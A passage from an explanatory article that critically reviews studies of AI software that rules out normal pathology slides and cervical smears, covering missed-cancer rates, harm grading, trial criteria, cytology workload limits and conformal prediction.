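A diagnostic biopsy whose slides go unread gets no such later check. Xu and colleagues also tested BRAVE on breast biopsies, again with a threshold that had given an NPV of 100% on their own earlier cases. In new patients, the software excluded 76.9% of the negative biopsies, but the NPV fell to 95.3% (confidence interval 93.7% to 96.9%), so about one in 21 unread biopsies would have been malignant. Few hospitals would accept that many missed cancers among women told that their biopsy was benign, although the paper describes these exclusions as safe.

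The potential saving also varied with the task. In the archived frozen sections from other centres, the software could rule out 68.5% of cases when looking for cancer in lymph nodes but only 8.8% when checking the edges of the removed tissue. Cancer left at an edge may consist of a few cells, so few slides scored low enough to be ruled out.

### Dropping the second pathologist in lung cases

Some hospitals have a second pathologist confirm a cancer diagnosis before treatment. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping research team, tested whether software could replace that second reading for lung samples. Under their proposal, a pathologist would still read every case but could sign it out alone if their program, PulmoFoundation, is confident that the sample is malignant.

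The relevant error is a false positive, in which benign tissue receives a confident malignant score. The study therefore uses positive predictive value (PPV), the share of items classed as malignant that are malignant. In new patients at one hospital in Guangzhou, the software would have removed the second review for 172 of 250 biopsies (68.8%), all of which were malignant, and for 225 of 271 frozen sections (83.0%), of which two were benign (a PPV of 99.1%).

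Guo and colleagues decided in advance that the PPV had to be at least 99%, but they chose the score threshold afterwards. They took the lowest score that met the requirement in the same group of patients, so the software was bound to reach 99% if any suitable score existed. The model had not been trained on these patients, but the threshold was not tested on new ones. The researchers fairly describe the resulting scores as "candidate operating points" for future testing, although elsewhere they call them locked.

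The high PPV also reflects how common cancer was. At least 223 of the 271 frozen sections were malignant, so at most 48 were benign. The software confidently scored two of those, about 4%, as malignant. At that rate, in a laboratory where half of the frozen sections were malignant, the PPV could be no higher than about 96%, well below the researchers' requirement.

A false positive would reach the patient only if the first pathologist also called the tissue malignant. The simulation counts only the software's errors, so it does not show how often both would be wrong about the same case. If the same inflamed or distorted tissue misleads both pathologists and software, their errors will coincide more often than by chance, and a second pathologist would be most useful in those cases.

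Guo and colleagues estimate that the frozen-section rule would spare their hospital about 1,350 second reviews a year. It would spare none at a hospital that does not routinely require a second review. The researchers also simulated omitting IHC stains on surgically removed lung tissue when the software confidently predicted a positive result. This would have avoided 323 of 726 stains (44.5%), but the prediction would have been wrong for about 11 of those omitted. The researchers accepted a lower PPV of 95% for these stains because pathologists interpret several markers together and may notice a single wrong prediction from the other results.

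## Clinical reviews of missed biopsies and the COBIx study

The simulations count every missed abnormality equally, whether it is a cancer or a patch of inflammation that no doctor would treat. Judging the harm requires going back to the patients' records. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors made by an artificial*, reviewed those records for IGUANA, the program Graham and colleagues tested on 5,054 slides from Coventry and Warwickshire to rule out normal large-bowel biopsies.

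IGUANA classed 220 abnormal slides as normal. They came from 164 of the 2,080 patients, or about one in 13. A consultant in gut pathology and a trainee re-examined the slides and agreed on a diagnosis for each. A clinical team then reviewed the patients' histories, colonoscopy findings and records, and judged what would have happened if the software had reported the slides as normal and no pathologist had seen them.

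### What IGUANA missed

The two pathologists could retrieve 218 of the 220 slides.

| Diagnosis on review | Slides |
|---|---|
| Active or chronic inflammation, including granulomas | 109 |
| Hyperplastic polyp | 31 |
| Collagenous or lymphocytic colitis | 21 |
| Possible polyp, needing deeper sections to confirm | 16 |
| Low-grade adenoma | 13 |
| Normal, or a change too slight to matter | 10 |
| Abnormal fragment, possibly from another sample | 4 |
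| Adenocarcinoma | 1 |
| Other | 13 |

Half of the misses were cases of inflammation. IGUANA's developers had not trained it to recognise granulomas, small clusters of immune cells that can point to Crohn's disease. But IGUANA also missed ordinary inflammation it should have been able to detect, and Evans and colleagues do not know why.

When the reviewers noted why a slide was hard to read, they most often said that the abnormality took up only a small part of it. In one adenoma, IGUANA marked the abnormal glands correctly, but the rest of the tissue was normal and the program classified the whole slide as normal. On another slide, the abnormal fragment was so small that the program left it out of the analysis. Only six of the 218 images were of poor quality, so rejecting blurred or folded slides beforehand would have prevented few of the misses.

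Unlike a pathologist, IGUANA cannot order deeper sections, ask a colleague or check what the endoscopist saw. On the 16 slides with possible polyps, even the reviewers could not make a firm diagnosis without more sections, so any immediate report would have been premature.

### Grading the harm

Evans and colleagues used a five-point scale from the Royal College of Pathologists, designed for reviewing pathologists' own errors. They could judge the whole case in 129 of the 164. In 34 of the other 35, IGUANA had analysed only some of the patient's biopsies, and in the remaining case the patient had no records on the hospital's system.

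| Harm | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on care | 114 (88.4%) |
| Minimal | For example, a delay of less than three months | 10 (7.8%) |
| Minor | For example, a delay of more than three months | 3 (2.3%) |
| Moderate | Moderate illness from delayed or unnecessary care | 1 (0.8%) |
| Major | Severe illness, loss of an organ or its function, or death | 1 (0.8%) |

The missed cancer, presumably the case of major harm, was an adenocarcinoma made up mostly of signet-ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. Evans and colleagues suggest that IGUANA missed it because of this unusual appearance. Signet-ring cancers also tend to grow as loose cells instead of forming glands, so they are a poor fit for a program that bases its score on glands. One major harm in 129 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

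Most of the other harm came from missed inflammatory disease. Of the 15 patients who would have been harmed, six had active or chronic inflammation and five had microscopic colitis (collagenous or lymphocytic colitis), even though it is rare. Microscopic colitis causes persistent watery diarrhoea, but the bowel usually looks normal through a colonoscope, so the diagnosis depends on the biopsy.

The misses would have delayed treatment for 11 of the 15 patients, diagnosis for two, and follow-up for the other two.

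### How far the review reassures

Evans and colleagues conclude that IGUANA may be more suitable for adoption than one would expect from its error rate. Their review shows that most misses would have done no harm, but it did not test the setting a hospital would probably use.

The 220 misses were 10.4% of the abnormal slides, so IGUANA's sensitivity was about 90%. Graham and colleagues based their workload projections on a sensitivity of 99%. At that setting, IGUANA would have missed only about 21 of the Coventry slides, but it would have removed just 32% of all slides from pathologists' work, compared with about 60% at the setting used in the review. A hospital would have to accept more misses to get the larger reduction in workload.

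A stricter setting could change the proportion of misses that are harmless. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would catch the borderline slides but still miss the abnormal ones that IGUANA scored as most clearly normal. If the signet-ring cancer was among those, cases of major harm would make up a larger share of the remaining misses, though there would be far fewer misses in total.

Of the 114 harmless cases, 40 were harmless because other biopsies from the same patient had revealed the disease. This protects only patients who have several biopsies, and it depends on what the laboratory does when IGUANA flags just one of them. If the whole case goes to a pathologist, the pathologist can also examine the missed slide, but the software saves less work. If the laboratory automates the report on each specimen separately, the patient still gets a diagnosis, but the report may understate how much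 of the bowel is diseased.

In another 39 cases, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed and that needed no further action. These misses were harmless because of the disease itself, so similar misses are more likely to be harmless in other hospitals too.

Evans and colleagues also graded each missed slide as if it were the patient's only one. Graded this way, 57.1% of the misses could have caused some harm, though the harm would have been minimal in nearly three-quarters of those. The researchers consider this an overestimate, which is fair for patients with several biopsies. For a patient with a single biopsy, it is probably more accurate than the case-level figure.

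The pathologists knew each slide's original diagnosis when they re-examined it, which could have influenced their new diagnoses. The clinical team also had hindsight. It judged two misses harmless because the patients' symptoms had gone away by themselves, which nobody could have relied on when the report was issued.

Of all 2,080 patients, 15 would have come to harm, or about one in 140. It is unclear whether pathologists would have done better or worse, because the review did not grade their errors on the same biopsies. They would probably have missed some of the mild inflammation too, but few would likely have passed a signet-ring cancer as normal tissue.

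The review was not independent of the developers. Its authors include Simon Graham, who led the IGUANA study, and David Snead. A preprint of that study, *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel* (2022), lists Snead as affiliated with Histofy, a company that grew out of the University of Warwick's research. Developers are well placed to explain their program's errors, but people with no stake in it would be better judges of whether the errors matter.

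### A normal report without a pathologist

Many of the same researchers have since worked on COBIx (Colon and Rectal Endoscopic Biopsy), a related program. The protocol for its validation study, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025), describes a service in which the software would report normal biopsies by itself. The report would go into the patient's electronic record and possibly to their phone through the NHS App. A pathologist would examine the slides only at the clinician's request or as part of a quality check.

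COBIx produces an automated report for normal tissue and sorts the remaining specimens by urgency and by whether they contain a growth, such as a polyp or cancer. Pathologists would read all of the remaining specimens, starting with the urgent ones.

The protocol's workload figures come from seven British hospital services in 2019. Large-bowel biopsies made up 17.8% of their histopathology requests, more than the 10% that Graham and colleagues estimated, and pathologists reported 34.5% of those biopsies as normal. Normal large-bowel biopsies were therefore about 6% of all requests, which is the most that even a perfect version of COBIx could remove from the pathologists' queue. The researchers argue that a normal slide needs about as much scrutiny as an abnormal one, and planned to time pathologists on new cases.

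The University of Warwick's *COBIx* project page suggests that sending normal results directly to patients would reduce their worry and their enquiries to clinics. But patients who receive a normal result this way may be less likely to go back to a doctor if their symptoms continue, and a doctor who doesn't know about the symptoms won't ask a pathologist to check the slides. The protocol includes role-play sessions in which patients and clinicians discuss such results, including false negatives.

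The university also expects COBIx to find small areas of cancer that pathologists could overlook. Many of the abnormalities IGUANA missed were small, which gives some reason for doubt. COBIx may do better because it combines a whole-slide classifier with a second network that identifies individual cells. However, its prototype was worse at detecting inflammation than growths, and missed inflammation caused most of the harm in the IGUANA review.

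### How the study tests COBIx

The study compares COBIx with pathologists on 10,000 adult cases from ten NHS sites, averaging about three specimens each. According to the protocol, 8,900 cases come from archives and 1,100 are new. Pathologists report the new cases as usual, so COBIx's mistakes can't affect those patients' care.

Each site looks for about 100 archived cases with rare or unusual diagnoses, including lymphoma, tuberculosis, parasites and signet-ring cancer. The researchers also aim for 30% of cases to come from patients in minority ethnic groups. They use up to 1,000 further cases to refine the program, but keep them out of the main test. Unlike in the IGUANA simulation, they set the main threshold beforehand, using other data.

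A study pathologist reviews every specimen to provide the reference diagnosis. The pathologist may have written the original report, and supervised trainees, laboratory scientists or medical students can also do the review. If COBIx puts the specimen in a different category, at least three pathologists decide which category is right and can order deeper sections or extra stains. If the panel overturns the site's diagnosis, the researchers tell the hospital so that the clinical team can reconsider the patient's care.

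The panel is a strong check on disagreements, but it does not review specimens that COBIx and the study pathologist both call normal. The study therefore counts any errors they share as correct results. Such errors are likely because COBIx learned from pathologists' diagnoses and may have learned to miss some of the same abnormalities.

Suppose 6,550 of 10,000 specimens are abnormal, pathologists overlook 1% of those, and COBIx also misses half of the overlooked ones. About 33 abnormal specimens would then get a normal report without appearing among the study's errors. Using a different pathologist for the reference diagnosis would catch some of them. Rereading a random sample of the specimens that both the pathologist and COBIx classified as normal would give an estimate of how many remained. If a careful panel reread 300 and found no disease, the true rate of shared errors would probably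 be below 1%.

Histofy helps generate COBIx's predictions and, according to the University of Warwick, owns the algorithm. Nasir Rajpoot, one of the study's principal investigators, is Histofy's chief executive, according to its partner Source BioScience, a laboratory company. Snead is the chief investigator. The university and the sponsoring hospital trust also hold intellectual property in the project. A separate clinical trials unit does the statistical analysis, which is a useful safeguard, although the unit belongs to the same university.

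The protocol scheduled the clinical results for 30 June 2026, but they do not appear to have been published by early October. The study's entry in the public register, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), was last edited on 17 June 2026 and lists the study as completed, with 10,594 cases enrolled but no results. One site, Wolverhampton, withdrew after contributing 65 cases, and other sites made up the shortfall.

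### How many errors the criteria allow

The study's researchers will consider COBIx a good tool if its sensitivity is at least 95% and its negative predictive value (NPV) is at least 90%. Until the study has results, these criteria are the best guide to how much error they would accept.

At the seven services' average abnormality rate of 65.5%, 10,000 specimens would include 6,550 abnormal ones. With a sensitivity of exactly 95%, COBIx would miss 5% of these, or about 328. If the NPV is exactly 90%, those 328 would be a tenth of the specimens classed as normal, so COBIx would issue about 3,275 automated reports, of which one in ten would be wrong.

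COBIx would need a specificity of about 85% to produce those numbers. The share of wrong reports would vary considerably between hospitals even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Abnormal share | Automated reports per 10,000 specimens | Wrong reports | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (Coventry slides in the IGUANA study) | 5,165 | 210 | 4.1% |
| 49.3% (Oxford) | 4,578 | 247 | 5.4% |
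| 65.5% (average of seven services) | 3,275 | 328 | 10.0% |
| 73% (Glasgow) | 2,672 | 365 | 13.7% |

The figures in the last three rows appear to be based on requests, whereas the study's are based on specimens. A patient with an abnormal biopsy often has normal ones from other parts of the bowel, so the abnormal share of specimens is probably lower than the abnormal share of requests. This may explain why only 42% of the Coventry slides were abnormal, although the protocol's figures imply that about 66% of Coventry's biopsies were. The estimate of one wrong report in ten may therefore be too high for ordinary work.

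The study's rare cases, by contrast, increase the abnormal share and are probably harder to recognise, so COBIx's NPV should be lower in the study than in routine use. If more than about 69% of the specimens were abnormal, a program that missed exactly one abnormal specimen in 20 (95% sensitivity) could not reach an NPV of 90% even if it passed every normal specimen.

An NPV of 90% is easy to achieve where normal tissue is common. At the setting that Evans and colleagues reviewed, IGUANA's NPV was about 93%, so it would have met the NPV criterion for COBIx while missing one abnormal slide in ten. Most of the protection against missed abnormalities therefore comes from the sensitivity criterion.

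The first version of the protocol (ISRCTN, 2023) set a stricter standard, requiring both sensitivity and NPV to be above 98%. With 65.5% of specimens abnormal, an NPV of 98% would allow at most 70 wrong reports per 10,000 specimens and require a sensitivity of about 99%. The current criteria allow more than four times as many wrong reports.

The researchers lowered the standard in March 2024, about three months after the first sites began enrolling cases. The protocol's list of changes includes the new figures but no reason for them. The interim analysis was still months away, so the researchers were probably not reacting to the study's own results.

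The researchers also changed what happens if COBIx does badly at the interim stage. They now leave it unchanged if its interim sensitivity is at least 94% and its NPV at least 88%. Otherwise they retrain it on the interim cases and test the new version only on other cases. This is a sound way to test a revised program, but a poor interim result no longer stops the study, as it would have under the first version.

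Many of the permitted errors could be trivial, as they were for IGUANA, but the current protocol no longer counts some trivial errors. The first version defined a normal specimen as one with no evidence of disease. The current version also allows slight abnormalities that don't matter, so passing slides like the ten that Evans and colleagues judged normal or nearly normal would no longer count as an error. Missed hyperplastic polyps would still count as errors, although most are harmless.

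If COBIx's misses were as harmful as IGUANA's, about 38 of the 328 wrong reports would cause some harm at the case-level rate, or 187 at the slide-level rate. About two would cause major harm, though that estimate is based on a single patient. Both programs look for the same diseases, but COBIx may miss different ones, so these are only rough estimates.

The researchers plan to use clinical details and colonoscopy findings to reduce false negatives and make reporting safer. For example, a laboratory could send every biopsy taken for persistent diarrhoea to a pathologist, whatever its score. This would protect patients with microscopic colitis, but pathologists would again have to read many normal biopsies.

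## The record of automated screening of cervical smears

American regulators first allowed software to exempt slides from human review in 1998, for cervical smears. In a smear test, also called a Pap test, a nurse or doctor collects loose cells from the surface of the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. The aim is to find precancerous changes early enough to remove them.

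Cervical smear screening was automated first because there are so many smears and so few contain serious disease. In Greater Manchester, where *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested automated reading on smears from more than 70,000 women, about 1.2% of smears showed moderate or severe abnormalities. Staff therefore spend most of the day searching tens of thousands of normal cells per slide for a few abnormal ones. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* gives staff shortages, ergonomic problems and the consequences of missed disease as reasons for automating the search.

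Smears are also easier for software to assess than biopsies. The cells are mostly separate, so a program can examine them one by one, whereas a pathologist reading a biopsy also has to judge how cells form glands and layers. Doctors usually follow up an abnormal smear with colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and often with a biopsy, before making a final diagnosis. Most precancers grow slowly and women return for another smear every few years, so a later test can catch what an earlier one missed.

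### AutoPap and the unread quarter

The machine the FDA approved in 1998 was AutoPap, made by NeoPath. The agency had already approved it in September 1995 for rechecking smears that a person had read, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. NeoPath then applied to use it before any human reading. An FDA advisory panel backed the application 8–0, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

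AutoPap scored each slide on how likely it was to be abnormal and ranked the slides by score. Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues (1997), in *AutoPap System Performance in Screening for Low Prevalence and Small Cell Abnormalities*, examined how well the scoring worked on two difficult kinds of slide, those with few abnormal cells and those whose abnormal cells were small. The approval, which PubAnnotation reproduces in a version for a newer type of slide, allowed AutoPap to classify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review and required it to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use AutoPap on slides they had designated as high risk.

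The second reviews reduced the saving. Under routine practice at the time, a laboratory read every slide once and rechecked a random 10%, which took about 110 readings per 100 slides. With AutoPap, it could read 75 slides once and recheck 15, or 90 readings in total. Leaving a quarter of slides unread therefore saved about 18% of readings, before counting any slides the machine could not process.

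The evidence for AutoPap's approval came from more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes how each slide first went through routine reading and random rechecking, and then through AutoPap. The study thus compared two complete laboratory workflows on the same slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the AutoPap workflow produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than existing practice.

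That result supports the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show that the unread slides were free of disease. Rechecking the 15% of slides the machine selected should find more errors than rechecking a random 10%, and the gain could outweigh the abnormalities missed in the unread quarter. A laboratory could have adopted the better rechecking and still read every slide. The British trial later measured the disease in the unread group separately.

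Other machines still required a person to look at every slide. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, selects small areas, known as fields of view, for a cytotechnologist to examine. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) explains that the slide is negative if those fields look normal and the sample is adequate. Otherwise the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide. In 2008 the FDA approved a version of FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, that also guides the reader to selected fields.

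### The MAVARIC trial

MAVARIC compared manual reading with the Hologic and FocalPoint systems in the NHS screening programme. Kitchener and colleagues randomly assigned 24,566 samples to manual reading alone and 48,271 to a paired group, in which staff read each slide both manually and with automation. The worse of the two results determined the woman's care. Women with high-grade abnormalities went to colposcopy, and those with low-grade abnormalities went only if they tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers.

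The main outcome was the number of women found to have CIN2+, meaning moderate or severe precancer or cancer. Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). For severe precancer or cancer alone, it was 5% less sensitive. The trial could measure only relative sensitivity, because women with two negative readings did not go to colposcopy and disease that both readings had missed could not be counted.

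In most of the missed cases, the software had displayed the abnormal cells, but the person looking at them did not recognize them as abnormal. Staff generally found the assisted work more monotonous and preferred manual reading. This may have contributed to the errors, but the trial did not test whether it did.

Readers using automation examined an estimated 60% to 80% more slides per day, but the cost per case of CIN2+ was almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation-assisted reading because its lower sensitivity and marginal cost-effectiveness outweighed the extra output.

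The trial's results better supported leaving some slides unread. FocalPoint classed 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides accounted for only 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. At the trial's overall rate of about 1.5%, 10,000 women would include about 150 with CIN2+. About five of them would have slides among the 2,200 left unread, or one in 470 unread slides. The same number of slides picked at random would include about 33 from women with CIN2+.

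The fully automated step therefore seems to have missed less disease than assisted reading, though the 8% figure combines both manufacturers' systems and the 3.1% figure applies to only one. This may be because the machine excluded only the slides it scored as most clearly normal, whereas assisted readers relied on a few selected fields for every slide.

The researchers called the no-review option very reliable and expected it to save money even if staff still gave the slides a quick manual check. By their own cost figures, however, reading all slides manually would be better value if the NHS were willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ found, which is less than the trial's average cost per case.

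### Limits on slides per day

Software that speeds up reading won't reduce a cytotechnologist's workload if the employer assigns more slides. Concern about overloaded laboratories predates automated screening. A presentation by a consortium of cytology organisations, CETC (2012), cites a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into laboratory errors that led to missed cervical cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year.

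Rules under that law set a maximum of 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist and reassess it at least every six months. According to Gutierrez, who presented the FDA's analysis, the limit of 100 came from expert consensus. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, sets a limit of 80 for gynaecological slides.

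Assisted reading raised the American maximum from 100 slides a day to 200 or 170, according to Gill (2012) in *Automated Cytology Workload*. The manufacturers' instructions did not explain how to count a slide that a cytotechnologist had examined both by selected fields and in full. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that government inspectors found laboratories counting such slides inconsistently.

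In 2010, the FDA issued a common formula. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist examines only the selected fields, as one if they read it all manually, and as one and a half if they do both. If a share *f* of slides needs a full reading after the fields, the average slide counts as:

0.5 × (1 − *f*) + 1.5 × *f* = 0.5 + *f*

The daily maximum is then 100 / (0.5 + *f*).

| Slides needing a full reading as well | Maximum slides per day |
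|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 10% | 166 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 30% | 125 |
| 50% | 100 |

A laboratory with many abnormal or inadequate samples therefore gains little from the machine. If half its slides need both examinations, the limit is the same as for manual reading.

The FDA warned that exceeding the limit puts the detection of cancer and precancer at risk, and that laboratories should never treat the maximum as a target. A study from the same year by Elsheikh and colleagues, cited by CETC, suggests that even the permitted numbers may be too high. It found significantly lower accuracy when cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep system read more than 100 slides a day, half the number the formula allows if no slide needs a full reading. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of fewer than 70 slides a day and less than seven hours of screening.

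Gutierrez also describes a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study that timed 102 cytotechnologists. The median time for a full manual reading was close to the 4.8 minutes that the law implies. A limit based on the time within which three-quarters of readings were complete, to allow for slower ones, might have to be below 100 slides a day.

He proposed letting the imaging system calculate each person's limit from their recent reading times. This could reward rushing, because shorter times would raise a person's limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the times used in the calculation within a fixed range. That would reduce the problem, but it would not test whether faster readers were missing more disease.

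### AI systems in current use

Newer systems use neural networks but still need a person for every slide. The FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system on 31 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*. Genius scans the slide, which can hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and displays a gallery of 30 images of cells or cell clusters, with up to 30 more on request. The user must review the entire gallery before giving a result, whereas AutoPap left a quarter of slides unread. If the diagnosis is uncertain, the user must go back to the glass slide. A pathologist reviews abnormal cases.

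The FDA's decision, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, describes a study of 1,994 slides at four American laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist read that laboratory's slides manually, then with the older ThinPrep imager, then with Genius. A separate panel set the reference diagnosis. The table shows how often the teams recognised high-grade precancer or cancer as such.

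| Laboratory | Manual reading | With Genius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| All four | 74.0% | 81.5% |

Nearly all the overall gain in sensitivity came from laboratory 3, where manual reading was unusually poor. At the other three laboratories combined, sensitivity was 80.1% with manual reading and 80.7% with Genius. Genius also lowered specificity at this threshold from 97.2% to 94.8%, so more women would have a false alarm about serious disease.

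In many of the errors in the table, the team saw an abnormality but graded it too low, and the woman could still have had follow-up. Complete misses are more dangerous, and Genius did not reduce them for serious disease. Teams called high-grade precancer normal in 23 of 762 readings with each method. They called cancer normal in four of 96 readings with Genius and one of 96 manually, but those readings came from only 32 slides and the difference could be due to chance.

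Everyone completed the three sessions in the same order, so practice could have improved the results with Genius, as it could have with the software in the Porto experiment. Abnormal slides were also unusually common. They made up between 31% and 39% of the slides at each laboratory, whereas about 5.5% of results in the MAVARIC trial were anything other than negative. Readers probably stay alert more easily when about one slide in three is abnormal than when one in eighteen is.

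The FDA counts each Genius case as half a slide, which allows 200 cases a day if none also needs review on the glass slide. That could mean examining 6,000 gallery images in eight hours. The agency's analysis found almost no relationship between review time and sensitivity among the 12 cytotechnologists, whose median times per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. But a skilled reader can be both fast and accurate, so comparing 12 people doesn't show how speeding up affects one person's accuracy. The cytotechnologists also fitted the study around other work, so it could not measure the effect of reading 200 cases in a day.

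Larger datasets have revived the case for leaving some smears unread by humans. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, from 2020, covers about 700,000 women. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had called normal, and the paper suggests that software could exclude most normal smears from manual reading. If they disagreed with just under 1%, they would still have thought that nearly 10 in every 1,000 women the AI called normal had an abnormality, though many such abnormalities are mild. The comparison also can't reveal errors that the AI and the cytologists both made.

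Some screening programmes have cut the number of smears by changing the test. In the Netherlands, laboratories test for HPV first and read smears only from women who have the virus. Most women do not have HPV, so this removes far more slides than AutoPap was allowed to. The remaining smears are more likely to be abnormal, which leaves fewer for software to rule out. Since July 2023, Dutch laboratories have used computer assistance for about 10% to 20% of the smears they read, according to *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*.

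### Which lessons apply to biopsies

The reassuring result for FocalPoint's unread slides depends heavily on how rare serious disease was. If software for large-bowel biopsies also left 22% of slides unread and missed 3.1% of the abnormal ones, it would miss 203 abnormal slides in every 10,000 at the COBIx protocol's rate of 65.5% abnormal. About one in 11 of the 2,200 unread slides would be abnormal, compared with one in 470 for CIN2+ on smears. Many of the bowel abnormalities would be trivial, but the difference is too large for the smear record to be evidence that leaving biopsies unread is safe.

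An abnormality missed in a biopsy is also harder to correct than one missed in a smear, because a normal result may end the investigation and biopsies are often not routinely repeated. MAVARIC could check the smears against tissue diagnoses, but a study of biopsies has to rely on extra stains, independent panels or the patient's later health.

The errors of assisted readers are more likely to carry over to biopsies. In MAVARIC, people failed to recognise abnormal cells that the software had shown them, so showing a pathologist the right area of a biopsy may not be enough. Biopsy work differs in that a pathologist can see the surrounding tissue and order more stains, but the trial gives good reason to measure the accuracy of the pathologist and software together instead of assuming that it will match the better of the two.

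Cytology also shows that laboratories may use faster reading to have each person read more slides. The American limits apply only to cytology, so they would not stop a hospital from assigning each pathologist 25% more biopsies if reading time per biopsy fell by 20%. The pathologist would then work the same hours with less time for each case, and a timed experiment at a comfortable pace would no longer be a good guide to the error rate.

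## Tests of software that refers uncertain cases to a pathologist

Rule-out programs such as AutoPap and IGUANA score each slide and leave those below a threshold unread. A low score should mean that the tissue is normal, but the software may also give a low score to a disease that was missing from its training data. A classifier trained to choose between "benign" and "cancer" has no "neither" option, so its two probabilities always add up to 100%. It may therefore assign a probability of 97% to the wrong category when a slide shows a rare lymphoma or comes from a scanner that renders colours differently.

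Dolezal and colleagues gave slides of other cancers to a program that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. The program classed 21.5% of the slides as one of the two lung cancers with high confidence, even though it was designed to estimate uncertainty (cited in Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, 2024). Researchers have since tried several ways of detecting such slides and referring them to a pathologist, so that the software decides only the rest.

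### Good averages that hide failures

A hidden subgroup is a set of samples on which software does much worse than its average accuracy suggests. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their program for detecting cancer in prostate biopsies was wrong on 14 of 794 ordinary biopsies (1.8%). On 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, including benign growths that mimic cancer and cancers that resemble benign tissue, it was wrong on 44 (25%). It called 10 of the 71 cancers in this rare group benign, compared with 10 of the 354 cancers in the ordinary group.

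If one biopsy in 100 had such a pattern, the overall error rate would rise only from about 1.8% to 2.0%, so a validation study on consecutive patients could easily miss the problem. Researchers have to collect the rare samples deliberately, as the COBIx team did, and they can only collect the kinds they think of.

Software can also achieve high average accuracy by relying on a clue that often accompanies the right answer. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* describes a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples. For example, programs that predicted mutations in the BRAF gene could rely on another tumour feature that often occurs with them. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested programs within narrower groups, such as only high-grade breast cancers. The study covered the prediction of molecular features rather than diagnosis,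 but a diagnostic program could fail in the same way.

All the patients at a new hospital can form such a subgroup, because the hospital's stains, scanners and mix of diseases differ from those in the training data. BRAVE, the breast program described earlier, missed no cancers among the cases used to set its threshold but missed some elsewhere.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction adds a step after training. Developers hold back some labelled cases, called the calibration set, and score how badly the software's output fits each correct label. A common score is 1 minus the probability the software assigned to the correct label. A cancer scores 0.05 if the software gave it a 95% probability of being cancer, and 0.60 if the software gave it 40%.

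Suppose ten calibration cases have these scores, in order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60

The developers choose an error rate, *ε*, that they can tolerate. With *n* calibration cases, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.

For an error rate of 20%, *k* is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the cut-off is 0.35. For 10%, *k* is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, and the cut-off is 0.60.

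For a new biopsy, the software keeps each label that scores no higher than the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35, it keeps "cancer" if the probability of cancer is at least 65% and "benign" if that probability is at most 35%. With a cut-off of 0.60, it keeps "cancer" if the probability is at least 40% and "benign" if it is at most 60%.

| Probability of cancer | Labels kept at 20% error | Labels kept at 10% error |
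|---|---|---|
| 95% | Cancer | Cancer |
| 62% | None | Cancer |
| 50% | None | Both |
| 10% | Benign | Benign |

The software gives a definite answer when it keeps a single label. It refers the biopsy to a pathologist if it keeps both labels, because it cannot distinguish between them at the required confidence, or if it keeps none, because neither label fits well.

The method works because a new case from the same source as the ten is equally likely to fall at any of the 11 places in the ranking. It falls above the ninth score two times in 11, or 18% of the time, which is within the chosen 20%. An error rate of 5% would require an eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the software would have to keep both labels for every biopsy. A 5% rate needs at least 19 calibration cases.

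The guarantee limits only how often the correct label is missing from the list, so software that always lists both labels would meet it without saving any work. The limit applies to all cases together, and the error rate among those with a definite answer can be higher. If 1,000 biopsies have an error rate of 1% but only 100 get a definite answer, all ten errors could fall among those 100, making their error rate 10%.

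### Results on prostate biopsies

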